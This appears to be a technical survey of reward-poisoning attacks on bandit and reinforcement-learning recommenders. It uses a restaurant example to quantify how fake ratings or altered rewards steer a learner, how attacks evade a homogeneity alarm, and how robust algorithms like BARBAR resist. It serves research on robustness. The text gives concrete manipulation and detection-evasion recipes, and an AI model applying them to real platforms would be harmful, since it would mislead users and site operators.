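If the site accepts only rewards between 0 and 1, the attacker's strongest attack on the noodle bar is to record a 0 for every visit. After n pulls, the bar's index is then equal to its width, 3σ√(ln T / n), and UCB does not pull it again before round T only if this width is at most 0.5. For T = 10⁶, this takes 9σ² ln T / 0.5², or about 125 pulls. Since 60% of those visits would have led to a booking, the attacker erases about 75 bookings, 13 times the cost of the single unbounded alteration.

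The two costs also grow at different rates.

| Rounds | Cost of one unbounded alteration | Pulls overwritten with 0 | Cost of overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4.7 | 83 | 50 |
| 10⁶ | 5.7 | 125 | 75 |
| 10⁹ | 6.9 | 187 | 112 |
| 10¹² | 8.0 | 249 | 149 |

The overwriting attack comes from Rangi and colleagues, who prove that it works against any algorithm whose normal regret is of order log T. Every non-target arm appears to the learner to have a mean of 0, so the target looks like the best arm if its own mean is above 0. The learner's low-regret guarantee then limits how often it pulls the other arms, and each such pull adds at most 1 to the attacker's cost. The attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm or the means, or to see the clean rewards.

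Rangi and colleagues also analyse a gentler version, which lowers each reward by about twice the estimated gap. In the example, this would reduce the noodle bar's observed mean to 0.4. UCB would pull it about 3,100 times in the first million rounds, at a total cost of about 620. The cost is higher than for the harsher version because UCB takes longer to rule out an arm that looks only slightly worse. The gentler version also produces negative rewards when a visitor has not booked, so an attacker limited to 0 and 1 would instead have to erase about a third of the bookings at random.

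Bounding the rewards barely protects epsilon-greedy. The attacker still only has to bring the noodle bar's average below 0.5, which he can do by erasing about 12 of the roughly 71 bookings from its exploratory pulls. Under these settings, misleading UCB takes less manipulation than misleading epsilon-greedy when altered rewards are unbounded, but about six times as much when they are bounded.

### Why UCB keeps coming back

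Rangi and colleagues show that no attack within the range can mislead UCB at a cost below order log T. Their proof uses a property they call conservativeness. Their UCB has the width √(8 ln t / n), and if all observed rewards lie in [0, 1], it pulls every arm at least ln(t/2) times by round t, for large enough t. With two arms, this holds from about round 13,000, and each arm has at least 14 pulls by round one million. This guarantee is deterministic, so it holds even if an attacker invents every reward.

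The proof supposes that some arm has fewer than ln(t/2) pulls by round t, and looks at the rounds between t/2 and 3t/4:

- The neglected arm's width is above √8, or about 2.83, throughout this period. Its average is at least 0, so its index is above 2.83.
- Any arm with more than 8 ln(3t/4) pulls has a width below 1. Its average is at most 1, so its index is below 2.
- UCB therefore cannot choose such a well-explored arm while the neglected one is available. The other arms run out of permitted pulls after a number of rounds of order log t, long before the period is over, and UCB has to return to the neglected arm.

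The reward range sets a lower limit on the neglected arm's average and an upper limit on the other arms' averages. An unbounded attack removes the lower limit. If one false reward brings the neglected arm's average down to −12, a width of 2.83 is no longer enough to raise its index above 2.

From the lemma, Rangi and colleagues derive a limit on what a small amount of tampering can do. Suppose the total alteration C is at most (log T)^(1−c), for some fixed c between 0 and 1. After an initial period that makes up a vanishing share of the T rounds, every arm has more than C pulls, so C/n is below 1. A number below 1 is smaller than its own square root, which gives

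C/n ≤ √(C/n) ≤ √(ln t / n).

Tampering thus causes a shift of at most 1/√8 of the confidence width, or about 35%. UCB then works almost as usual. Its effective width is somewhat smaller for the best arm and somewhat larger for the others, but its regret stays sublinear.

The initial period ends once ln(t/2) exceeds C, so the argument also covers any total of at most κ ln T, for a fixed κ below 1, and limits regret to order T^κ. This is slightly more than the theorem states. A successful attack on UCB within [0, 1] therefore needs a total of order log T, and overwriting with 0 uses a total of the same order. The constants differ greatly, however. For a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, while overwriting requires a total of about 265 in the restaurant example with this wider confidence interval.

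The theorem assumes that altered rewards stay within a range. Without that assumption, the small attack on UCB would contradict it. For T = 10⁸ and c = 0.1, the theorem covers any total alteration up to 13.8, and its proof limits the pizzeria to about 32 million pulls plus a term of order log T. Suppose an attacker lowers the noodle bar's first reward by 13. With only one pull, the noodle bar's width reaches just 12.1 by the last round, so its index never rises above 0.2. UCB would then choose the pizzeria in all but one of the 100 million rounds. Both results are correct because the false reward, between −13 and −12, lies outside the assumed range.

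Rangi and colleagues extend the theorem to attackers whose total manipulation is limited only on average, but with a much weaker conclusion. By Markov's inequality, the actual total can exceed (log T)^(1−c/2) with probability up to (log T)^(−c/2), in which case the regret may be linear. The regret bound therefore contains the term T·(log T)^(−c/2), which is about half of T for c = 1/2 and a million rounds.

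### Fake ratings

In the model of Zeng and colleagues, the learner treats ratings from fake accounts as real. These ratings change an arm's average and raise its pull count, which narrows its confidence width. A fake rating can therefore replace a pull that UCB would otherwise need.

If fake ratings may have any value, an attacker needs only one per non-target arm to mislead UCB. When an arm has N ratings with average m, a single fake rating of N(ℓ − m) + ℓ brings the average down to exactly ℓ. In the attack by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker waits until an arm has log T/δ₀² genuine pulls, where δ₀ is a parameter the attacker chooses. The attacker then sets ℓ at 3σδ₀ below a cautious estimate of the target's mean, which keeps UCB from choosing the arm again until after round T.

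With δ₀ = 0.2, σ = 1/2 and a million rounds, the attack begins after 346 genuine pulls. If we ignore estimation error, the attacker must bring the noodle bar's average down to 0.2, which takes a single fake rating of about −138. When ratings must lie between 0 and 1, it takes a batch of 692 zeros.

An attacker who acted earlier would need much less manipulation. After one genuine visit with a typical reward, either one fake rating of about −7.5 or 126 fake zeros would keep UCB away from the noodle bar for a million rounds. Zeng and colleagues measure each fake rating by its distance from the arm's true mean. By that measure, the totals are about 8 and 76, close to the 5.7 and 75 for altered rewards. This calculation assumes that the attacker knows both means. An attacker who has to estimate them from the ratings needs to wait for more data.

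A sudden batch of hundreds of zeros might also trigger an alarm. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose a second version that adds at most f fake ratings per arm at a time and then pauses. They calculate the pause so that the ratings added so far keep UCB from choosing the arm until the next batch. The fake ratings can also be a mixture with an average somewhat above zero, which looks more natural but takes more ratings.

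They tested both versions of the attack on UCB with ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and chose the least popular film as the target. Each choice of a film gave a reward of 0 or 1, with a mean equal to the film's share of positive ratings. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time under either version, even when batches contained at most 10 ratings. UCB chose each of the other nine films 346 times before the attack on that film began, which accounts for most of the remaining 0.32%.

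When the same fake ratings were added at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time. By the time most of them arrived, the popular films presumably had so many genuine ratings that the fake ones had little effect. Limited tampering therefore has to come early, before the learner has collected much data on the arms the attacker wants it to avoid.

The theorem for bounded fake ratings does not cover this experiment. It requires the target's mean to exceed the lowest permitted rating by more than 3β(1) + 3σδ₀, where β(1) is the possible error of an average based on one observation. In the experiment, β(1) is about 1.8, so the mean would have to be more than 5 above the lowest rating, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack itself only needs the current cautious estimate of the target's mean to be above the lowest rating, and this becomes easy once the target has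 enough pulls. For ratings between 0 and 1, the experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem.

The model also assumes that the site collects genuine ratings only for the restaurants it recommends, but many people would find the noodle bar on their own and rate it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that these genuine ratings dilute the fake ones, and that if genuine ratings keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to add fake ratings at a steady rate too. His cost would then grow in proportion to T. Their learner also doesn't filter or audit ratings, as a real platform might.

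### Attackers who know less

Of the attacks described so far, those that change the rewards least rely on details of the algorithm, such as UCB's confidence width. Jun and colleagues describe a simple alternative for an attacker who knows the arms' means. Whenever the learner pulls an arm that is better than the target, the attacker subtracts the difference in means plus a small margin from the reward. The target is then the best arm in the data the learner sees, and any algorithm with regret of order log T will pull the other arms only about log T times. If the attacker doesn't know the means and subtracts a fixed amount A, the attack works only if A is larger than the biggest difference in means between the target and a better arm.

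*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an adaptive attack that causes linear regret at a cost of order log T. The attacker doesn't need to know the mean rewards or the algorithm. Liu and Shroff assume sub-Gaussian clean rewards and put no limits on the altered ones. Rangi and colleagues describe their result for rewards in [0, 1] as similar but somewhat stronger.

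Attacks of this kind cost roughly the amount subtracted per pull times the number of times the learner pulls non-target arms. A learner that deliberately explores more raises this cost, and algorithms designed to resist tampering make use of this.

Liu and Shroff also consider an attacker who changes stored data. Their example is a news site that records clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night. Before the update, the attacker changes the log so that the algorithm will choose the target next, or will do so with high probability if it is randomised. They measure the size of an attack by the sum of squared changes, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. For epsilon-greedy and UCB, finding the smallest attack is a quadratic optimisation problem with linear constraints, and it always has a solution.

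Suppose a log contains 700 noodle bar visits with an average reward of 0.6 and 300 pizzeria visits with an average of 0.5, and the site uses epsilon-greedy. The smallest change that makes the averages equal is to lower each noodle bar reward by 0.03 and raise each pizzeria reward by 0.07. Raising the rewards of the pizzeria, the attacker's target, makes sense here because he changes the log only once. If the log accepts only 0 and 1, he can instead change 31 of the pizzeria's zeros to ones, which puts its average just ahead.

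The guarantee that a solution exists depends on rewards being unbounded. Suppose the site uses UCB, rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and a log of 1,000 visits includes only 5 to the noodle bar. Even if the attacker records all 5 as 0 and all 995 pizzeria visits as 1, the noodle bar's index is 1.76 and the pizzeria's is only 1.13. UCB will therefore choose the noodle bar next, whatever rewards within that range he writes into the log.

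The attacker's task is harder still in a warm start, where the learner starts from the log and then continues with live visitors whose rewards the attacker cannot change. For UCB to avoid the noodle bar for a million rounds, the log must contain at least 125 noodle bar visits, all recorded as 0. With only 100 such visits, UCB returns to the noodle bar around round 67,000. From then on, genuine bookings raise the noodle bar's average faster than the additional pulls shrink its width, so UCB keeps choosing it. If recorded rewards could take any value, the attacker could keep UCB away for the full million rounds by lowering one of the 100 rewards by about 66. Zeng and colleagues cite a related paper from 2026, *Beyond Reward Suppression*, on near-optimal offline attacks against warm-start bandits with bounded rewards.

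*Observation-free attacks on stochastic bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) studies attackers who cannot see what the learner chooses. It deals with a class of "mean-based" algorithms, and Zeng and colleagues note that this class includes UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy.

If altered rewards may take any value, such an attacker can mislead UCB with very little information, because UCB starts by pulling each arm once. With two restaurants, he can lower the noodle bar's potential reward by 6.1 in both of the first two rounds, without knowing which restaurant comes first. Only the alteration in the round when UCB picks the noodle bar takes effect, and UCB then avoids the noodle bar for a million rounds. The two alterations total 12.2, including the one that has no effect. If altered rewards must stay within [0, 1], altering the same two rewards could erase at most one observed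 booking, and UCB would soon return to the noodle bar.

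## When does an attack need the target arm's mean to be positive?

An attacker who may report only rewards between 0 and 1 can lower the best arm's reward to 0 but no further. If the target arm's rewards are also always 0, the learner has no reason to prefer it. Overwriting every other arm's reward with 0 therefore works with little manipulation only if the target's mean is above 0. This condition is unnecessary when altered rewards have no lower limit. An attacker who also raises the target's rewards can avoid it too, but this takes much more manipulation.

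### The cost of overwriting with 0

Rangi and colleagues bound the cost of this attack using the learner's own regret guarantee. With K arms and a target mean of μ, each overwritten arm has an apparent gap of μ. UCB's regret is at most of order log T / Δ per inferior arm, so in the problem it sees, its regret is at most of order (K − 1) log T / μ. Each pull of a non-target arm adds μ to that regret. The number of such pulls is therefore at most of order

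(K − 1) log T / μ².

The expected number of altered rounds and the expected total change are of this order too.

In the restaurant example, the noodle bar gets about 9σ² ln T / μ² pulls if we ignore the target's confidence width. With σ = 1/2 and a million rounds, that is about 31/μ². In the table, the target's mean varies while the noodle bar's stays at 0.6.

| Target's mean | Noodle bar pulls | Bookings erased |
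|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 345 | 207 |
| 0.1 | 3,100 | 1,900 |
| 0.05 | 12,400 | 7,500 |
| 0 | 500,000 | 300,000 |

The last row does not come from the formula, which would require dividing by 0. A restaurant with a mean of 0, perhaps because it has closed, never gets a booking. Once the attacker has erased the noodle bar's bookings, both averages are 0 and UCB shows the two restaurants equally often. The site loses 300,000 bookings, but the attacker has to erase just as many, and the number he erases grows in proportion to T.

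An attacker who only wants to cause linear regret can choose a different target. The target that requires the least manipulation is the inferior arm with the highest mean, which here is the pizzeria.

### What counts as positive

The target arm's mean must exceed the lowest reward that the attacker can make the learner record, which is 0 when the permitted range starts at 0. If a site adds 1 to every reward and to both ends of the range, each arm's average rises by 1, but the confidence widths and UCB's choices stay the same, so the target's mean must then exceed 1.

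A restaurant that averages 1.0 on a scale from one to five stars has a positive mean, but it is the lowest possible mean. A target that averages 3 stars is halfway up the scale, like a mean of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ rescaled to 2, UCB still shows the noodle bar 125 times. The total change is about 300 stars because the scale is four times as long.

This floor applies to the altered rewards, whatever the range of the genuine ones. Suppose genuine rewards are always 0 or 1, but the database accepts any number and the learner does not clip. The attacker can then record −0.5 for every noodle bar visit, which makes even the closed restaurant look better by 0.5. UCB again shows the noodle bar about 125 times, and the total change is about 137. A single early reduction of 6.2 would also be enough, consistent with the √(log T) total change needed for unbounded attacks. If the learner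 reads negative values as 0, the floor applies again and the target arm's mean must be positive.

Some learners for heavy-tailed rewards also rely on a sign condition, but it concerns the tails of the clean rewards, not an attacker's range.

### Smaller reductions

If the noodle bar's mean is Δ higher than the target's, the gentler attack by Rangi and colleagues lowers the noodle bar's observed mean to about μ − Δ instead of 0. The number of pulls then depends on 1/Δ² instead of 1/μ².

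The lower bound of 0 still matters, because μ − Δ cannot be negative if all observed rewards lie in [0, 1]. The pizzeria meets this requirement easily, but if the target mean were 0.2, the noodle bar's mean would have to fall to −0.2, which is impossible.

Whenever the gentler attack is possible, Δ is at most μ, so overwriting with 0 needs no more pulls and no larger total change than the gentler attack. With L = 9σ² ln T, overwriting removes about (μ + Δ)L/μ², which is at most 2L/μ, while the gentler attack removes about 2L/Δ. The gentler attack's only advantage is that the altered record looks less suspicious.

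### Raising the target's rewards

When the target's mean is 0, an attacker restricted to [0, 1] can make it look better than the other arms only by raising its rewards. Suppose he erases all noodle bar bookings and also fakes a booking in a fraction q of the rounds in which the site shows the closed restaurant. The closed restaurant then appears to have a mean of q, and the total change is about

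qT + 0.6 × 31/q².

A larger q means more fake bookings but fewer visits to the noodle bar. For a million rounds, the best choice is q ≈ 0.033, with about 33,000 fake bookings and 17,000 erased ones. That total of 50,000 changes is a sixth of what overwriting alone would take. With the best q for each T, the total grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is much faster than log T, but its share of T still approaches zero. An attack therefore needs a positive mean to keep the number of changes logarithmic in T, but some attacks with sublinear growth work without one.

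*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) obtains a similar result without assuming that rewards come from fixed distributions. In an adversarial bandit, each arm has an arbitrary sequence of losses between 0 and 1. Algorithms such as Exp3 choose arms at random to keep regret at order √T whatever the sequence. The attacker must keep altered losses in [0, 1], so he can raise an arm's loss no higher than 1. He needs to know only how fast the algorithm's regret can grow.

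In the easy case, the target arm's loss is at most 1 − ρ in every round, for some fixed ρ > 0. The attacker reports a loss of 1 whenever the learner picks another arm. Because the learner sees only the loss of the arm it chose, it behaves as if the reported losses were real, and its regret guarantee applies to them. Each non-target choice adds at least ρ to its regret, so an algorithm with regret of order √T makes at most order √T/ρ such choices, and the attack cost has the same order.

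In the general case, the target's loss may be 1 in some or all rounds. The attacker then also lowers it when necessary to keep it below 1 by a margin that shrinks over time. For an algorithm with regret of order √T, the best margin in round t is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round one million. If the target's clean loss is always 1, these reductions add up to at most about 42,000 over a million rounds. The number of non-target choices and the total change the attacker makes to the losses are both of order T^(3/4). Ma and Zhou prove that no attack designed to work without knowledge of the algorithm can achieve a lower order.

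They also show that promoting a target arm does not always cause linear regret in this setting. Suppose one arm always has a loss of 1 − 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, and the target always has a loss of 1. If T is a million, always choosing the target adds only 1,000 to the learner's total loss. An algorithm that guarantees sublinear regret under attack may therefore still choose the target almost every time.

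### Different means for different visitors

A site may know details such as a visitor's age or past bookings before it recommends a restaurant. In a linear contextual bandit, each arm's mean reward is a linear function of these features, and each arm has its own unknown coefficients. An attack has to make the target look best for every kind of visitor.

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) assumes that every arm's mean is above 0 and at most 1 for every visitor. The attacker replaces each non-target reward with zero-mean noise. Since the target's mean is positive for every visitor, the target then has the highest mean observed reward. The attack works against any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T, and the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards also grows more slowly than T.

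The bound here applies to the clean means, though noise can make individual rewards negative. With this bound, the attacker knows in advance that 0 is below the target arm's mean. Without it, he would have to estimate a low enough level and adjust it as data arrive. The observed rewards would then have no fixed distribution, and an algorithm's usual regret guarantee would not apply to them.

Garcelon and colleagues raise this objection to Liu and Shroff's adaptive attack, described earlier as working against any algorithm. They drop the bound for LinUCB, the version of UCB for linear rewards, because they can analyse how it responds to changing rewards. For algorithms in general, they report only experiments, in which the cost of an adaptive attack grew more slowly than T.

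### Arms that share a parameter

In a linear stochastic bandit, each arm has a known feature vector x, and its mean reward is the inner product of x with an unknown vector θ that all arms share. Lowering one arm's rewards changes the learner's estimate of θ, and so also changes its estimates for the other arms. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) shows that an attack can then be impossible if the total change to the rewards must be sublinear in the number of rounds, even when the target arm's mean is positive.

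In their example, θ is (1, 1) and there are three arms:

- The target has features (0, 1) and a mean of 1.
- The second arm has features (1, 2) and a mean of 3.
- The third arm has features (−1, 2) and a mean of 1.

If the attack succeeded, the learner would pull the target in nearly every round. A sublinear amount of tampering could not noticeably change the average of so many rewards, so the learner would correctly estimate the second coordinate of θ as 1. The attacker could influence only the first coordinate, a. The other two arms would then have estimated means of 2 + a and 2 − a. At least one of these is 2 or more for any a, so the target, with its mean of 1, would never look best. Without the third arm, the attacker could choose a = −2, which lowers the second arm's estimated mean to 0, below the target's.

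The general test is to find a false θ of length at most 1 that leaves the target's mean unchanged and puts the target as far as possible ahead of every other arm. This lead is called the margin, and by the paper's theorem a sublinear attack exists if and only if it is positive. In the example the margin is −1, before the rescaling needed to meet the limit on length. The learner needs no special defence in such a case, since the proof shows that ordinary LinUCB resists the attack.

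Wang, Xu and Wang conclude that ordinary bandits, where each arm has its own coordinate in θ, are always attackable. Their proof lets the other arms' false means fall as far as necessary, but θ can have length at most 1, which does not always allow this. With K arms and a target mean of μ, the lowest false mean that all the other arms can share is −√((1 − μ²)/(K − 1)). This is below μ only if μ > −1/√K, or about −0.58 for three arms, so the limit on θ never prevents the attack when the target's mean is 0 or more.

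An attacker who doesn't know θ must first learn the target's mean. He can make the target look best for the first √T rounds, observe its true rewards and then run the test. Against LinUCB, this takes total corruption of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate corruption, the best version of the attack takes order T^(4/5).

### When one choice affects the next

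In a Markov decision process, each action earns a reward and also influences the learner's next state. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy, which specifies an action for every state. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that altering rewards is not always enough to achieve this if the rewards must stay in [0, 1].

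Suppose a site plans a visitor's evening by recommending a bar and then a nearby restaurant. The target policy starts with a wine bar, which 30% of visitors book. Half of all visitors then go to the harbour, where 90% book the recommended restaurant, and half go to the old town, where 10% do. The policy earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 bookings per evening. Starting at a beer hall instead would send everyone to the harbour. Even if the attacker erases all bookings at the beer hall, starting there still earns 0.9. He cannot erase the harbour restaurant's bookings without intervening often, because the target policy itself collects them on half of all evenings.

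Every mean in this example is positive, yet the target policy falls short by 0.1. If rewards had no lower bound, the attacker could record −0.2 for each beer hall visit, which would reduce the total to 0.7. Rangi and colleagues show that when rewards are unbounded, altering them is always enough, and that this takes manipulation of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

With bounded rewards, the attacker can succeed if he can also replace the learner's actions. When the site recommends the beer hall, he sends the visitor to the wine bar and records a 0. Choosing the beer hall then appears to earn only 0.5, which is 0.3 less than the target policy. That difference is the wine bar's mean, so the target's mean reward again has to be above the floor. The general cost bound is of order √T divided by the smallest mean reward of any target action. The paper assumes positive means to avoid what it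 describes as minor technical issues with ties, but the bound becomes very large as the smallest mean approaches 0.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the margin test to linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The test compares actions by their expected total reward, including reward from later steps. The attacker must make the target action best in every state the target policy visits, without changing the rewards of the target actions. A sublinear attack exists if and only if the largest possible margin is positive. The paper calculates a margin of −0.1, the same as in the evening example, for a two-step counterexample by Rangi and colleagues.

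At a margin of 0, their argument covers only attacks that don't change the target's rewards. For example, the closed restaurant has a margin of 0 under a floor of 0, yet an attacker can steer UCB towards it at sublinear cost by faking a small share of bookings. A margin of 0 is also safe under the linear bandit theorem, which seems to need the same restriction.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the characterisation on four standard control tasks, which they approximated with learned linear models. Where the margin was positive, the attacked learner ended up with the intended behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases. Where it was not positive, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. These failures are weaker evidence than the theorem, since a different attack might have worked. In a separate experiment on synthetic problems, adding substantial noise to the reward parameters reduced the characterisation's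 accuracy to 60% for margins near 0, but hardly affected it for other margins.

A cap on each change can also make an attack impossible. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a standard learning algorithm still finds the best policy when the cap is low enough. For instance, in a bandit whose two arms have means 0.1 apart, changing each reward by less than 0.05 cannot reverse the order of the means.

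### Attacks that must pass a test

Lowering an arm's rewards after the learner has seen some genuine ones leaves a trace, because the arm's average drifts away from its earlier values. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, build an alarm on this, using a test of homogeneity, which checks whether an arm's rewards could all come from one distribution. After n pulls of an arm, the learner places an interval around its average with half-width

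β(n) = σ√((2/n) ln(π²Kn²/(3δ))).

The detector raises an alarm if the confidence intervals computed for one arm at different times have no point in common. Without tampering, all of these intervals contain the arm's true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of a false alarm is at most δ.

Whether a hidden attack on UCB can succeed depends on the target's mean and on r, the first reward from the first arm pulled, assuming that this arm is not the target. To avoid the alarm, the attacker must keep the arm's later averages above r − β(1) − β(n). UCB adds a confidence width to the average, and this width exceeds β(n) once enough rounds have passed, so the arm's index then stays above r − β(1). If r − β(1) is higher than the target's mean, UCB keeps returning to the arm and the attack fails. If it is lower, Wang, Wang and Wang give an attack that stays hidden and succeeds with high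 probability, changing rewards by a total of order log T.

With ten arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, β(1) is 0.36, so if the target's mean is 0.4, a first reward above 0.76 protects the learner. The first rewards of the other arms don't matter, because the attacker can use r as a reference and make them very low from the start. He has no such reference for the first arm, since the model doesn't bound the means.

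If rewards have a known floor of 0, an attacker can record 0 for every non-target reward from the first round. This never triggers the alarm, because those arms' averages are always 0. The test therefore doesn't protect against overwriting in a bounded range, although a site might well notice that a popular restaurant has no bookings.

In simulations with unbounded rewards, the alarm usually detected the attack by Jun and colleagues early, while the hidden attack continued to the end. The protection also depends on the algorithm. Wang, Wang and Wang construct a learner with regret of order log T that an attacker can mislead without detection, regardless of the target arm's mean or the first reward.

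## What regret can a learner guarantee against a limited corruption budget?

If the attacker must act before the learner draws an arm, the learner can keep its regret to order KC plus a term that grows like a power of log T, even without knowing the corruption budget C. If the attacker acts after the draw, the learner can get a guarantee of this form only if it knows C. A loss of order C is unavoidable in both cases.

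### Elimination at several sampling rates

A learner who knows C can widen its confidence intervals by C/n, as described earlier, but this adds regret that grows with C even when nobody tampers. To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of active arm elimination side by side. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Each copy keeps its own averages and pulls whichever of its remaining arms it has pulled least.

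The fast copy uses confidence intervals of nearly ordinary width, so a few early alterations can make it drop the best arm. The slow copy runs in only one round out of C, so if the total corruption is C, it receives at most 1 on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, it receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3, which is 9.9 for δ = 0.1%, however large C is. The slow copy therefore needs only slightly wider confidence intervals.

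When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too. If tampering makes the fast copy drop the noodle bar and settle on the pizzeria, the site mostly shows the pizzeria until the slow copy has enough data to rule it out, which takes order log(KT/δ)/Δ² pulls. The slow copy runs once in C rounds and divides its pulls among up to K arms, so the number of rounds needed is about KC times the number of pulls. The pizzeria therefore contributes regret of order KC log²(KT/δ)/Δ under tampering, but only log(KT/δ)/Δ without it.

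If the learner doesn't know C, it runs about log₂ T copies and uses copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). For a million rounds, that makes 20 copies. If C = 100, the seventh copy, which runs once in 128 rounds, is the first to receive less than 1 on average. Each copy's eliminations apply to all faster copies, so the seventh corrects the six before it, and the learner never has to find out which copy was slow enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order

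Σᵢ (KC log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / Δᵢ.

The term without C is there because each of the log T copies has to rule out the inferior arms for itself.

### BARBAR

In the bound above, C is multiplied by 1/Δᵢ, so tampering costs more when arms are close together. Gupta and colleagues remove this factor with BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It never drops an arm. It works in epochs of increasing length, and at the start of each it estimates every arm's gap from the preceding epoch alone. It then chooses arms at random, with probabilities that give each arm an expected

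λ / (estimated gap)² pulls, where λ = 1024 ln((8K/δ) log₂ T).

In epoch m + 1, BARBAR treats any estimated gap below 2^(−m) as 2^(−m), which limits the number of pulls. An arm that looks bad still gets about λ pulls per epoch, so its estimate can recover if tampering caused its poor record.

To see why C now enters only as an added term, suppose the attacker uses all of C in an epoch of N rounds. He has to alter rewards before the draw, so he can shift an arm's average by at most 2C/N, apart from random variation. This can seriously mislead the learner only about arms whose gap is at most of order C/N. In the next epoch the learner pulls such an arm at most about 4N times and loses order C/N each time, for a total loss of order C. Over K arms, the loss is of order KC.

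The influence of the tampering on the estimated gaps then shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch, while the maximum number of pulls grows by a factor of 4. The additional loss therefore halves each time, and its sum stays of order KC. The full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

KC + Σᵢ (log T / Δᵢ) · log((K/δ) log T).

BARBAR can lose this much when, for example, the best arm always gives a reward of 1, the others always give 0, and the attacker reports 0 for the best arm throughout an epoch of C rounds. All arms then look the same, so in the next epoch BARBAR pulls each of them a number of times proportional to C. Gupta and colleagues show that K disappears from the first term if the learner knows C or the best arm's mean, but they leave the general case open. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Liu, Li and Li on cooperating bandit learners contains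 a bound with C in place of KC.

These guarantees describe growth rates, and their constants are large. With two restaurants, δ = 5% and a million rounds, λ is about 9,000. The first three epochs last about 377,000 rounds, and the fourth would last another 1.15 million. In all four, BARBAR cannot yet distinguish a gap of 0.1 from zero, so it shows the noodle bar and the pizzeria equally often and loses about 50,000 bookings even if nobody tampers. Smaller constants might well work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

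### Why a loss of order C is unavoidable

Lykouris and colleagues give a short argument that no learner can guarantee expected regret below C/2, even if it knows the corruption budget C. One of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. For the first C rounds, the attacker reports 0 for both, which uses 1 unit of the budget per round. The learner can't tell the arms apart from these reports, so for at least one assignment of the rewards it chooses the wrong arm in at least half of these rounds on average and loses at least C/2.

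A smaller gap doesn't help the learner either. If the two payoffs differ by only 0.1, each wrong choice adds a tenth as much regret, but the attacker can hide the difference for ten times as long. All rewards in the example lie in [0, 1], so the lower bound also applies to attackers who may report values outside that range.

The argument concerns regret on the clean rewards. Regret on the altered rewards is zero during these rounds, because both arms appear to give the same reward. Gupta and colleagues point out that Exp3 can keep regret on the altered rewards at order √T for any amount of corruption.

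However, Lykouris and colleagues prove a lower bound of order C for altered rewards too, if the learner's regret is of order log T on clean data. Such a learner rarely pulls an arm that looks inferior, so for some C it pulls that arm only a bounded number of times between rounds C and 3C. The attacker makes the best arm look inferior for the first C rounds and then stops. With a probability that does not shrink as T grows, the learner fails to detect the change in the next 2C rounds.

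### When one alteration can use the whole budget

Both algorithms for weak attackers assume that clean and observed rewards lie in [0, 1], so an attacker needs at least C rounds to use up a budget of C. Both proofs use this assumption to show that random sampling dilutes the tampering. They apply a concentration inequality whose bound depends on the largest term and the variance. Because no alteration c exceeds 1, c² is at most c, so the total corruption limits the variance.

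Suppose C = 200, so the slow copy runs with probability 0.5%. If the attacker makes 200 alterations of size 1, the slow copy receives 1 unit of corruption on average, and the chance that it receives more than 10 is about one in 100 million. If the attacker instead makes a single alteration of size 200, the slow copy receives all of it with probability 0.5% and none of it otherwise. The average is still 1, but the high-probability bound of ln(1/δ) + 3 fails for any δ below 0.5%.

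If the site doesn't clip rewards, a single large corruption can break the regret guarantee. Take the version with two copies, two restaurants, δ = 0.1% and 10¹² rounds, and suppose the attacker lowers the noodle bar's potential reward by 200 in the first round. With probability 0.5%, the slow copy is running in that round and, if it starts with the noodle bar, it records a reward of at most −199. Once it has also pulled the pizzeria, the two averages differ by at least 199. The two confidence widths add up to about 161, so the slow copy drops the noodle bar for good, and so does the fast copy. The site then loses about 10¹¹ bookings, whereas the guarantee would limit regret to the order of 10⁸ except with probability 0.1%.

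If each alteration is at most b, the same inequality shows that the slow copy receives at most b ln(1/δ) + 3 in corruption. A learner who knows b could widen the slow copy's intervals to allow for this amount. But if b can be as large as C, the allowance must be at least C, and running the slow copy less often is no better than running a single copy with its intervals widened by C/n.

BARBAR's proof has the same gap. In the earlier example, the learner chose the noodle bar with probability 2% in each round of a 10,000-round block, and many small alterations adding up to 100 shifted the average by about 0.01. A single alteration of 100 has no effect with probability 98% and shifts the average by about 0.5 with probability 2%. BARBAR recovers because it discards old data after each epoch. A rough calculation suggests that its expected regret still grows only in proportion to KC, since the larger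 loss is proportionally less likely, but the high-probability bound no longer holds.

Clipping observed rewards to [0, 1] solves the problem for both algorithms, because no alteration can then change a reward by more than 1. Both proofs apply without further change. The guarantees require a known range for clean rewards.

### Attackers who act after the draw

Random sampling gives little protection against a strong attacker. For example, once the fast copy has dropped the noodle bar, every visit there must come from the slow copy, so the attacker knows which rewards to alter. He can then use the whole budget on the copy that was supposed to receive almost none of the corruption.

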